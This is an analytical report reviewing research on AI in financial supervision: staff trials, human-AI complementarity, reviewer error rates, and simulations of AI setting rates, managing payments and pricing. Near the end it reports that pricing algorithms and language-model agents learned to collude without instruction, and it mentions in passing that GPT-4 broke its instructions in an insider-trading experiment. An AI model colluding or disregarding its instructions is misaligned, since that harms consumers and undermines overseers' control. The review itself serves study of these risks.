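A correct warning can also come too late. According to Fouliard and colleagues, an authority takes several quarters to decide to raise the countercyclical capital buffer, and banks then typically have four quarters to comply. A warning one year ahead is therefore of little use for this tool. But predictions are less accurate over longer horizons. When Bluwstein and colleagues extended the warning period from two years to four, the AUC of their best model fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

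An authority also can't choose a remedy from a risk score alone. Two banks might each have a 30% chance of failing, one because it has too little capital and the other because nobody dares to challenge its chief executive. Requiring more capital could save the first but might only delay the failure of the second. To choose between remedies, the authority needs evidence of how each has worked at similar banks, which even an accurate model for predicting failure doesn't provide.

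## Experiments on people working with AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned financial supervisors to work with or without an AI tool and compared their decisions about firms. The closest evidence comes from trials in which central bank staff answered questions about documents and data. Researchers in other fields have studied in more detail how people respond to AI advice, but their participants, such as police officers and volunteers sorting photographs, had very different tasks from those of a bank supervisor.

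### Trials with central bank staff

The Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates the country's financial firms, tested AI in a trial with 143 employees, about 7% of its staff (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*). Participants chose either a document task or a data task. The researchers then randomly chose who could use a tool based on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model.

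In the document task, participants answered questions about insurers' public solvency reports, such as whether a firm had clearly set out its board's responsibilities. Graders who didn't know which participants had used AI scored each answer from 0 to 4. The AI users averaged 2.21 and took 33 minutes, while the others averaged 1.89 and took 50. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and earlier test scores reduced the AI users' scoring advantage from 0.32 to 0.23 points.

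Part of that advantage may come from how the answers were marked. Participants could reasonably answer two of the questions with "yes" or "no", and 35% and 25% of the people without AI did so, scoring 0 or 1. Fewer than 5% of the AI users gave such short answers, because the tool wrote longer ones without being asked. A longer answer adds little for a supervisor who only wants to know whether an insurer has a risk committee.

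The AI users did best when one section of the report contained the whole answer, and worse than the others when they had to collect information from across the document. That is a serious limitation for supervision. The danger at the bank with the office loans becomes clear only to someone who combines the vacancy rates, the dates when the loans fall due and the rent assumptions, which might be in two different chapters and an annex.

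In the data task, AI lowered scores to 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for people without it, and did not make people faster. But the people without AI had a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables, and many who chose this task were data specialists. In a preliminary test without AI, 49 of 67 participants got full marks, so the tool had little room to help. The result is a good reason not to replace a specialist's spreadsheet with an AI chat tool, but it is weaker evidence about AI and data analysis in general, particularly since newer models are much better at calculation.

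The benefits were larger in a trial at the National Bank of Slovakia. In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly gave employees access to generative AI for tasks that resembled their ordinary work. Most participants improved in both quality and speed, and AI helped more with non-routine tasks than with routine ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Danielsson and Uthemann's view that AI suits routine supervision best, because they consider how well AI can do a task by itself, whereas the Slovak trial measured how much it helps a person. For example, a language model may help a supervisor a lot with a letter about weak governance, even if nobody would let it send the letter alone, but add little when the supervisor checks the totals in a bank's return, since older software already does that.

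In early 2024, Australia's conduct supervisor, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), ran a test that compared AI with people working without it. Riotact (2024) reports that staff and Meta's Llama2-70B model summarised the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers found wrong information and missing nuance in some summaries, which turned out to be the AI's. Llama2-70B is several generations old, so the test is weak evidence of what ASIC would find today.

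### Three analysts at the Federal Reserve

A much smaller experiment comes closer to what the ECB's supervisors do with Athena, which searches documents and summarises what it finds. In *Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction and data annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) asked three financial analysts to answer questions about the public disclosures of nine large European banks, such as how much a bank had lent to a given sector. The analysts answered some questions by reading the documents themselves. For the others, they used a tool that finds relevant passages and passes them to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they had to accept its first reply. Between two weeks and three months later, they answered the AI-assisted questions again, and this time they could ask the tool follow-up questions or open the documents.

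The researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the answer of an earlier team that had worked through the same documents by hand, with several rounds of review.

| Analyst | Score on a finance quiz | Score on an AI quiz | Correct without AI | Correct using AI's first reply | Correct when free to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.8% | 52.2% | 48.6% | 53.2% | 60.3% |
| B | 68.8% | 82.6% | 33.3% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
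| C | 87.5% | 21.7% | 72.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| All three | | | 52.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |

The analysts took 4 minutes per question without AI, about 20 seconds when they had to accept the AI's first reply, and a little over a minute when they could check it. Checking added less than a minute per question and raised accuracy by seven percentage points, though some of that gain may come from practice, because the analysts had already seen every question once.

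Analyst C knew the most about finance and was more accurate without the tool (72.9%) than with it (66.7%). If that were typical, an authority that gave everyone the tool would make its weaker analysts more accurate and its best ones slightly less accurate. But C answered only about 50 questions under each condition, so the difference amounts to about three answers. The overall improvement with checking is statistically significant across 494 answers, but they all came from three people, so it is weak evidence of how other analysts would do.

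Even in the best condition, a third of the answers differed from the earlier team's. On the hardest questions, which often called for judgement, the analysts were right 34.5% of the time alone and 40.7% of the time when they could check the AI. Extracting facts from disclosures is also only the start of supervision, and nobody in the experiment had to decide whether a bank was safe.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

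People often assume that a person and an AI will do better together than either would alone, a result researchers call complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments, which each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, gave 370 comparisons.

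On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 (Hedges' *g*, the gap in average performance divided by the typical spread of results), equivalent to losing 2.3 points on a test where scores typically vary by 10. Together they outperformed people working alone by 0.64 on the same scale. So AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about performance would have done better using only the stronger of the two.

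An authority often can't choose to automate a decision, because the law may require a person to make it. In that case, the gain of 0.64 over people alone matters more than the loss of 0.23. The loss matters when an authority is free to automate, as it might be with misreported time zones in trade data, and adds a human reviewer only because that seems safer.

When participants had to choose between fixed options, the combination of person and AI lost 0.27 relative to the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it gained 0.19. Few experiments tested creation, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In financial supervision, a combination may therefore do well at drafting an inspection report but badly at deciding whether to refer a suspicious trade.

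*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment on 758 consultants run with the Boston Consulting Group, found that AI helped with some tasks and harmed others that seemed about as difficult. Consultants with AI produced work of more than 40% higher quality on creative and persuasive tasks, but did worse than those without it on a business problem that required them to combine figures with interviews. Bank supervisors do something similar when they compare a bank's returns with what its managers told them.

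The strongest pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data concerned who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments they describe used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
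| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task know when to distrust the AI. This is a guess, but it fits both rows of the table. Experienced examiners might therefore benefit from working with an AI that is worse than they are, but get worse results with a better AI than it would get alone.

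The experiments behind these averages differed enormously, and their participants ranged from doctors to people paid for small online jobs. Most of the experiments also predate the language models that authorities now use. The later trials in Ireland, Slovakia and the United States used newer models, but none measured AI by itself. The Federal Reserve's analysts came closest, but they still wrote the prompts.

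### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Human review can make results worse when reviewers overturn more right answers than they correct errors. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 trading reports into those to close and those to refer to investigators, and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors but also overturns 10% of the right answers, or 90 reports, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. If she overturned only 2% of the right answers, or 18 reports, accuracy would rise to 93.2%.

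More generally, if the AI is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its right answers, then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

A reviewer raises accuracy only if *c*, the share of the AI's errors she corrects, is greater than *w* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *w* is the share of its right answers she overturns and *a* is its accuracy. If the AI is 90% accurate, *c* must be more than nine times *w*. The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves.

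| Accuracy of the AI | Required ratio of *c* to *w* | Right answers that a reviewer who corrects half the errors can afford to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The formula also gives an idea of how often people changed the AI's answers about the birds and the hotel reviews. Accuracy rose from 73% to 90% on the birds, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. It fell from 73% to 69% on the hotel reviews, so they must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers, and more if they also corrected any mistakes.

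A reviewer could therefore have all the expertise, information, authority and time that the OCC asks for and still lower accuracy, because the OCC's test covers whether she can intervene, not how often she is right when she does. To know whether review helps, an authority has to measure both *c* and *w*. Counting how often reviewers disagree with the AI isn't enough, since a reviewer who overturns 10% of all answers could be correcting every error or none of them.

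Accuracy is not always the right goal, though. Suppose that in 20 of its 100 errors, the AI closed a report on an insider dealer. A cautious analyst reopens ten of those cases, but also refers 90 innocent clients whose reports the AI had rightly closed. Accuracy drops from 90% to 82%. Whether her review does more harm than good depends on how serious each kind of error is. If each unnecessary referral wastes a day of an investigator's time, the review is worthwhile as long as catching an insider dealer is worth more than nine days of that time.

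Some field evidence from finance is more encouraging than the averages. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice didn't lower its quality. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in lending which suggests that banks shouldn't trust AI completely. Bankers and loan officers have an advantage over supervisors because they handle many similar cases and learn fairly soon whether a loan went bad. A supervisor who overrules a model's warning about a bank may not find out for ten years whether she was right, and may never find out.

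### Accepting the advice one already agrees with

Automation bias would push *c* towards zero, because a reviewer who accepts every output makes no corrections. But the bias is not as universal as discussions of AI sometimes suggest. In an experiment on advice in the public sector, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no sign of automation bias.

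A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this about equally whether the advice came from a person or a machine, so the problem was how people use advice in general. Software can't make decisions fair if officials follow its advice selectively in this way.

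*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime, found that officers trusted and followed the system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Officers who don't follow a machine blindly can catch its mistakes, but they can also reject correct recommendations when their own judgement is wrong.

Taken to an extreme, this habit would make AI useless. Suppose an examiner judges banks correctly 70% of the time and has a model that is correct 90% of the time, but follows it only when it agrees with her. Her decisions would be the same without the model, so she would still be right 70% of the time, but she would feel more certain because the model's answers matched most of her own. The police officers did not go this far, and neither they nor the people judging teachers were assessing banks. Still,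 supervisors who work with the same bank for years are likely to have firm opinions about its managers, so selective reliance seems at least as plausible a risk for them as blind trust.

An authority could look for this in its own records. Suppose a model issues warnings on 50 banks whose examiners had recently praised the management and 50 whose examiners had criticised it. If the warnings prove equally accurate in both groups, examiners should follow them about equally often. A large difference would suggest that examiners use the model to support opinions they already hold.

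### Explanations, confidence scores and simpler scores

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its decisions, but the evidence that this works is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that research at the University of Texas at Austin raises similar doubts.

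The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot errors in credit decisions. In some cases an algorithm had used incorrect data, and in others its logic was flawed. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, participants who saw a list of the data the algorithm had used found it harder to notice incorrect data but easier to challenge flawed logic.

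The first half of that result is odd, since a wrong figure seems like it should be easy to spot in a list of data. Perhaps a tidy list makes people feel that someone has already checked it. An authority shouldn't assume that an explanation will help its staff find the mistakes it is most worried about. For example, it would need to test whether supervisors given a particular explanation notice that a credit model used an office vacancy rate of 5% when the true figure was 25%. Supervisors know far more about credit than the FCA's participants, which could make them better at noticing such errors or only more confident.

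Authorities may still need explanations to meet their duty to give reasons, but an explanation that would satisfy a court may not help a tired reviewer.

Confidence scores did no better in the meta-analysis. Some of the Irish participants weren't sure whether to trust the tool's answers, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest displaying the model's confidence to build trust. But more trust improves decisions only when the AI's answer is right. If the tool displayed 95% confidence in a wrong answer, the reviewer would be less likely to correct it.

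In a randomised experiment, loan specialists saw which of a few bands the AI's estimate fell into, instead of the exact figure. The researchers had chosen the boundaries using a theory of how people misread finer signals. The specialists made better decisions than people who had only the loan application. A tool built this way might show a financial supervisor "high enough to inspect" instead of "37% chance of failure". This could stop her from worrying about the difference between 37% and 39%, but whoever sets the boundary makes much of the decision, as with alert thresholds.

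Training may matter more than any of these display features. Botti and colleagues' analyst B, who knew the most about AI, gained far more from the tool than the other two analysts. In the Irish data task, AI users with more experience of such tools also scored higher. Neither result shows that training works, because people who seek out new tools may differ in other ways. Fitzpatrick and colleagues considered adding a third group, given both the tool and training in writing prompts, but decided they had too few participants.

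### Judging first and planting errors

A supervisor who writes down her own view before she sees the AI's can't simply copy the AI's view. This takes almost as much time as working without AI, so an authority would probably reserve it for important cases or a random sample. But the Dutch police officers favoured advice that matched their judgement, and a supervisor who has already written down a rating may defend it even more stubbornly. In that case, judging first would reduce automation bias but worsen selective reliance.

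An authority could test which effect is stronger by having an AI rate 200 old inspection files on which several senior examiners have agreed. It could randomly assign supervisors either to see the AI's rating at once or to enter their own first, then calculate *c* and *w* for each group. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison of experiments did not cover whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

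It did not cover planted errors either. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons among those of real bags, and a supervisor could similarly insert wrong summaries or recommendations into the normal queue. This might keep reviewers alert, though a trial would need to confirm that. It could also measure how often reviewers catch errors, but the main difficulty is planting enough errors for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anything from 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to between about 50% and 70%.

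Planted errors can also encourage a reviewer to reject anything slightly unusual, if she knows that her manager counts the errors she misses but not the right answers she overturns. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and she catches 80% of its errors but overturns 10% of its right answers. For every 100 answers, she would correct eight errors and introduce nine. The test should therefore include cases where experts agree that the AI is right, and count how often she rejects them.

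Reviewers also need to be told afterwards which errors were planted, before any of them enters a bank's file. This is harder in supervision than at an airport, because a colleague may already have read the summary and remembered what it said.

### Dividing the cases instead of reviewing them all

Instead of having a person check everything the AI does, an authority could let the AI handle the cases it is good at and give the rest to people. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task in advance like this. In those experiments, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by an average of 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

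Giving analysts only the hard cases could improve results considerably. If 800 of 1,000 trading reports are easy, and the AI is right on 97% of those but only 62% of the 200 hard ones, it gets 900 right in total. If the authority gives all 200 hard reports to analysts who are right about 80% of the time, the total rises to 936. This is slightly better than the result for the careful reviewer who overturned only 2% of right answers, and the analysts read a fifth as many reports.

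Sending the hard cases to analysts works only if someone can identify them beforehand. If the 200 reports that reach the analysts are no harder than the rest, the analysts judge 80% of them correctly where the AI would have judged 90% correctly, and the total number of correct judgments falls to 880. The authority could sort cases by the AI's confidence, but then a person would see the cases where the AI is confidently wrong only if the authority also sampled the seemingly easy cases at random.

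Dividing work by task may be simpler than dividing it by case. The Irish results would suggest letting staff use the tool to find facts in a single section of a report, but not to assemble an argument from many sections or to replace a specialist's spreadsheet. In Slovakia, Marsal and Perkowski used their experiment to simulate the central bank assigning tasks to workers according to how much AI helped each worker. They estimated that output could rise by 7.3%, though the bank would still have to test this in practice.

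### Losing the skill to check

Machado fears a loss of skill, and Danielsson and Uthemann predict one. It would take years to appear, but the trials in Ireland and at the Federal Reserve tested tools that people had only just received. Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest longer studies.

Experienced supervisors may lose their skills through lack of practice, and new ones may never learn them. Comparing a person's work with her own earlier work would reveal only the first problem. The second may be the greater danger for an authority, because junior supervisors have learned to recognize bad loans by reading tedious loan files, which is also the work that AI takes over most readily.

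The existing trials show why managers might not notice that an analyst has lost skill. With the tool and the freedom to check, analyst B answered 75.0% of questions correctly and analyst C 66.7%, so a manager who saw only that work would think B was the better analyst. Without the tool, B answered 33.3% correctly and C 72.9%. B hadn't lost any skill during the experiment, but someone who had lost a great deal could produce equally good results with the tool.

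In the Irish document task, AI also seemed to narrow the gap between strong and weak participants. Those in the bottom half of the preliminary test went from 1.38 out of 4 on that test to 2.12 with AI in the main task, while those in the top half went from 2.67 to 2.28. The gap shrank from 1.29 to 0.16. Much of this probably had nothing to do with AI, because some people do well on a short test by luck and can't repeat it. Top-half participants without AI fell even further, from 2.72 to 2.05. To the extent that AI does even out results, it also removes a sign that a supervisor needs help.

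The missing skill would become obvious when the software failed. The tools in the Irish trial failed for up to three hours at a time during the week of the experiment.

An authority could measure the loss of skill by randomly selecting half of its supervisors to work without AI for one week every month, then asking all supervisors after two years to assess the same ten files unaided. It should analyse recent recruits separately, because they may never have learned to assess files without AI. Everyone should also review some AI drafts that contain known errors. Supervisors might become slower at reading loan files by hand but still be good at spotting a bad summary. The authority would then have lost a skill that it needs only during AI outages. If they could no longer spot bad summaries either, their approval would no longer protect anyone from the AI's mistakes.

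## Simulations of AI in crises and policy decisions

No authority appears to let AI set interest rates or decide how to resolve a failing bank, so nobody has a record of how well it would do. Researchers have put AI in charge of simplified economies, committees and banks. These simulations show how an AI behaves under rules the researchers chose. An AI that can't stabilise an economy made of two equations is unlikely to manage a real one. Success is weaker evidence, because the real economy may work differently.

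AI plays the policymaker in some simulations and, in others, someone the policymaker has to deal with, such as a depositor, a bank or a firm that sets prices. The policy simulations mostly concern interest rates, which are part of monetary policy, not supervision. Setting rates resembles macroprudential policy in that each decision affects the whole economy, but it is probably an easier task for AI. The US Federal Reserve has made more than 200 rate decisions since 2000 and has fairly clear goals, whereas macroprudential authorities have few crises to learn from and often disagree about their goals.

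### An AI that learned to set interest rates

Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, estimated how US inflation and output responded to interest rates between 1987 and 2007. They built two models of the economy from the same data, one with linear equations and one with small neural networks. The neural networks fitted the data about 25% better.

An AI then practised in these economies by reinforcement learning. Each quarter it saw inflation and the output gap, which is the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. It chose an interest rate of zero or more, and received a score based on the next quarter:

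score = −0.5 × (inflation − 2)² − 0.5 × (output gap)².

If inflation was 4% and output was 1% too low, the AI scored −2.5. Larger misses brought an extra penalty. After 500 practice runs of up to 50 quarters each, the researchers replayed 1987 to 2007 under different rules. The table shows the average loss, which is the score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Who sets the rate | Linear economy | Neural-network economy |
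|---|---|---|
| The Fed's actual decisions | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best AI rule for that economy | 1.80 | 1.04 |

The Taylor rule is a formula that raises the interest rate by fixed amounts when inflation or output is too high. The balanced-approach rule is the same except that it reacts twice as strongly to output.

The AI beat the Fed by about 45% in the neural-network economy but by only 6% in the linear one. The larger figure depends on an odd feature of the neural-network economy, where higher interest rates raise inflation when output is too low. This feature also explains why the Taylor rule did so badly there. Hinterlang and Tänzer think it may reflect the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers were getting cheaper. An AI trained in such an economy may learn to exploit that coincidence.

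The comparison also favours the AI because the researchers trained and tested it in the same simulated economy, which they had built from data on those 20 years, whereas the Fed had to decide without knowing what was coming.

The people in these economies don't change their behaviour when the central bank changes its rule, so the Lucas critique applies. Hinterlang and Tänzer expect the effect to be small because the Fed was already aiming at low inflation. They also tested the simpler AI rules in 11 standard economic models, in most of which people do adjust their expectations. In these models, the linear rule that had done best in the neural-network economy left inflation and output about 11% more variable than the Taylor rule. A version that also used the previous quarter's figures left them 19% less variable. The researchers couldn't test the nonlinear rules behind the 45% figure this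 way because the models only work with linear rules.

Policymakers could keep control of interest rates even if the AI's rules clearly performed better. One of these rules sets the rate at 0.86 + 1.35 × inflation + 0.78 × output gap. With inflation at 3% and output 1% above potential, it gives a rate of 5.69%, compared with 6% under the Taylor rule. A committee could read this formula, debate it and reject it. The study is therefore better evidence for letting AI design a rule than for letting it set rates unsupervised.

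More advanced learning methods don't necessarily do better. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compared nine learning methods on US data, and the best was one of the simplest, which keeps a table of how well each rate change has worked in each situation. But its score varied a lot, averaging −615 plus or minus 310. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a euro area model by Khundadze and Semmler in which the AI did at least as well on average as an established control method and coped better with shocks that affected the north and south differently.

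### A simulated Federal Reserve committee

A committee of twelve voting members sets the Fed's rates. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated this committee with twelve copies of the language model GPT-4o. Each copy received the economic data available at the time and a description of a real member based on biography and speeches. The simulated members discussed the economy and then the rate. The chair proposed a rate and the others voted. If a majority dissented, the committee adopted the median of the members' preferred rates.

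The researchers ran this for 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Errors are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Forecast | Average error, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings where the rate changed | Correct on rise, cut or hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 | 90.8% |
| Same opinions, mechanical vote | 7.5 | 13.6 | 93.1% |
| No change | 12.6 | 37.0 | 66.1% |
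| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 | 28.4% |

The simulated committee clearly beats a forecast of no change when the Fed changes rates. But the researchers gave it the actual current rate and the Fed's last statement before every meeting, so its earlier decisions never affected the conditions it faced later, whereas a real policymaker who raised rates too slowly in March would face higher inflation in June.

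The test also measures only how closely the simulation matches the Fed's decisions. In 2022 the Fed raised rates by 75 basis points at several meetings where the simulation chose about 50. The test counts these differences as the simulation's errors, but it can't show which choice was better for the economy. Most of the largest errors came when the Fed made unusually big moves. At the emergency meeting of March 2020, the Fed cut rates by 100 basis points, while the simulation cut them by about 35. An AI that reliably imitates ordinary decisions could therefore still respond too weakly in a crisis.

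In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, a presentation at the ECB, Holm-Hadulla (2026) described the research question as whether deliberation leads to different decisions from a rules-based vote. In the simulation, deliberation made little difference to the decisions. Leaving out the discussion entirely reduced the average error slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0. Leaving out either the round on the economy or the chair's opening remarks raised dissent by about 40%. Discussion made the agents agree more without making them more accurate, which is another reason not to treat agreement between AI systems as reassurance.

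Kazinnik and Sinclair also varied the committee's membership. In an imagined period of rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, they replaced four of the twelve members either with people who usually favour high rates or with people who usually favour low ones. After four meetings, the two committees' rates were 168 basis points apart. Telling the committee to care only about inflation had a smaller effect, raising the rate by about 6 basis points per meeting during the inflation of 2021–22. The figures come from different scenarios, and the larger one built up over four meetings. Still, they raise the concern that an AI policymaker's written objective may affect its decisions less than the rest of its instructions do.

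When the simulated President publicly demanded a cut of 100 basis points, the committee moved about 10 basis points towards it, although the demand contained no economic information. It moved about as far towards a demand for a rise. This could be a realistic imitation of people under pressure, or GPT-4o may just tend to follow whatever its prompt emphasises. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, but the second would be a serious weakness in an AI that read the news before setting policy.

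The results depended heavily on the simulation's design but little on the wording of the President's demand. The committee's response to a simulated oil shock was about a tenth as large as in earlier drafts, which used a simpler set-up. In the version that Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) published a year before, the average rate was 4.38% with political pressure and 4.42% without it, and there was more dissent under pressure. The researchers ran each pressure scenario five times, and the small margins of error they report measure how much those runs differed, not how closely the simulated committee matches a real one.

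### Had the model already read the answers?

GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of these meetings. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the model to recall the Fed's decisions without giving it any data, it recalled 97.2% of them. They nevertheless argue that the simulation didn't rely on memory. Its average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023, and 9.1 for the 22 meetings since. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall.

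This is good evidence that the agents weren't simply looking up the answer, but weaker evidence that memory didn't help at all. An agent trained on accounts of 2008 may interpret the early warnings of 2007 more pessimistically, even without recalling any particular decision. The simulation also classified only 78% of decisions correctly for the 23 meetings from 2023 to 2026, compared with 92% for earlier meetings. But accuracy was only 79% for 2015 to 2019, which the model's training data could have covered, so both periods may just have been harder to predict.

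Kazinnik and Sinclair also tried forecasting future meetings, predicting on 10 April 2026 that the Fed would cut rates later that month and raise them in June. The Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the system would have predicted both holds, but they already knew the outcomes when they ran it. From July 2026, they planned to lock in each forecast five to seven days before the meeting, alongside prediction-market odds. That is a much better design, though it covers only four meetings in 2026.

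Other simulations of the committee have the same problem and cover even fewer meetings. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had language models act out the meeting in five stages and reported accurate rate projections. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.75% accuracy for 2023 and 2024, better than *MiniFed*. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so this would be 15 out of 16, and one more mistake would have lowered the score by about six points. A model trained after 2024 could have had information about all 16 meetings in its training data.

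### Depositors who see a panic on social media

In research on bank runs, AI usually stands in for the public. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Kazinnik (2026) created synthetic depositors by giving a language model different demographic profiles. Each depositor saw a viral post about a bank in trouble and then decided whether to withdraw their money. According to the *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”*, some also saw a message such as an email or text from the bank, or a statement from the Fed or the President. Kazinnik compared the answers with those of real people before trying new versions of the messages.

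She then fed the estimated chances of withdrawal into a network model, in which one depositor's withdrawal can set off another's. If the language model's estimates are slightly too low or too high, this step can make the predicted size of the run badly wrong. For example, if 100 depositors panic and each withdrawal triggers 0.8 more on average, about 500 people will withdraw in total. If each withdrawal triggers 0.9 more, about 1,000 will.

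The comparison with real people makes this study more credible than a study of a language model alone. But people who answer a survey have no money at risk, so they and the model could be wrong in the same way. Real runs offer few chances to check this. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) cites research that found run-like outflows at 22 US banks in March 2023, and other research that linked the run on Silicon Valley Bank to posts on Twitter. It argues that no single description of what depositors know is likely to fit every run, partly because depositors react to posts about the run itself.

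For a policymaker, such a simulation is mainly a cheap way to compare drafts of a public statement before officials choose one. Kazinnik highlights direct, personal messages from the bank. The study is less useful for predicting how AI agents would manage deposits themselves, because a model told to answer as a 45-year-old teacher is imitating a person. A company's AI agent might have instructions to move cash at the first sign of danger, and it could do so at any hour.

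### An AI that manages a bank's payments

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested AI at managing the cash a bank uses for payments. Large payments between banks often settle one at a time and in full, so a bank needs enough cash at the right moment. Paying too early may leave it with nothing for an urgent payment, but waiting delays other banks.

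In their policy brief, *From prompts to payments*, Aldasoro and Desai asked ChatGPT's reasoning model how a bank should manage its cash and payments in different scenarios. Without special training, the model kept cash in reserve for possible shocks, put urgent payments first and balanced speed against the need for cash. Its answers were fairly consistent in simple scenarios but less so in more complex ones. The brief presents this as assistance for cash managers, which is a sensible reading, since the model did not control real payments.

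The model's caution is a mild form of hoarding, which may be wise for one bank but harmful if every bank does it. Suppose bank A owes bank B £10 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes A. Each has £10 million in cash, but each bank's AI keeps £5 million in reserve. None can pay until it receives money, so all three wait. If A had paid, B could have paid C and C could have paid A, and each would have ended the day with £10 million. The test had one AI facing a written scenario, so it couldn't show whether several AIs would block each other's payments or resolve the problem. A supervisor would need to know that before many banks adopted similar software.

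These studies show that language models can imitate depositors who run, and that one model hoarded a little cash when asked to manage it. Neither study shows that banks' AI agents would sell or withdraw together in a crisis. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) proposes a model in which the risk of this depends on how similar the agents are and how closely their actions are linked, but he says his data don't validate the full model.

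### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Researchers have better evidence of coordination in pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

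Retaliation makes competing unprofitable. Suppose two banks each earn £15 million a month while both pay savers a low rate. If one offers a better rate, it earns £20 million in the first month, but its rival then matches the rate and both earn £5 million a month for the next three months. The bank that competed first earns £35 million over the four months instead of £60 million.

The algorithms in that study needed a very large number of rounds to learn this. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) later found that pricing agents based on language models also reached high prices, but did so quickly. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

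These findings concern AI as something to supervise. A conduct supervisor who searched the emails between two banks' pricing teams would find no agreement, because the teams never made one. She could learn more by testing copies of the banks' pricing software, making one offer savers a better rate and observing how the other responds. She could also ask for the instructions each bank gave its AI, but a model can break its instructions, as GPT-4 did in the insider-trading experiment.

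### How to build a more informative simulation

To test whether AI could handle a crisis, an authority would need scenarios that the AI has not read about. The authority could ask the AI to forecast real events, or it could invent a country with its own banks and laws. It could also use live market data, as in *When Agents Trade*, a benchmark mentioned by Gong that tests language models on current stock and cryptocurrency prices. An invented crisis can still resemble 2008 too closely, so the authority should include some crises in which the obvious historical lesson is wrong.

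It would also need comparison groups of experienced officials who face the same crises with the same information and the time they would have in practice. The AI should also be compared with simple rules, since in the Fed simulation a mechanical vote did about as well as a discussion among twelve agents. One exercise would not be enough, because if the AI did better than the officials in six crises out of ten, luck alone would produce a result at least that good 38% of the time.

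The hardest requirement for a simulation is that its participants adapt to the policy. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) propose using reinforcement learning to represent people who can't work out the best decision in advance. Hinterlang and Tänzer describe an earlier version in which households learned what to do over time. Real firms can also take part. According to the Systemic Risk Centre, the Bank of England's 2024 system-wide exercise let firms change their strategies as conditions changed during the simulation.

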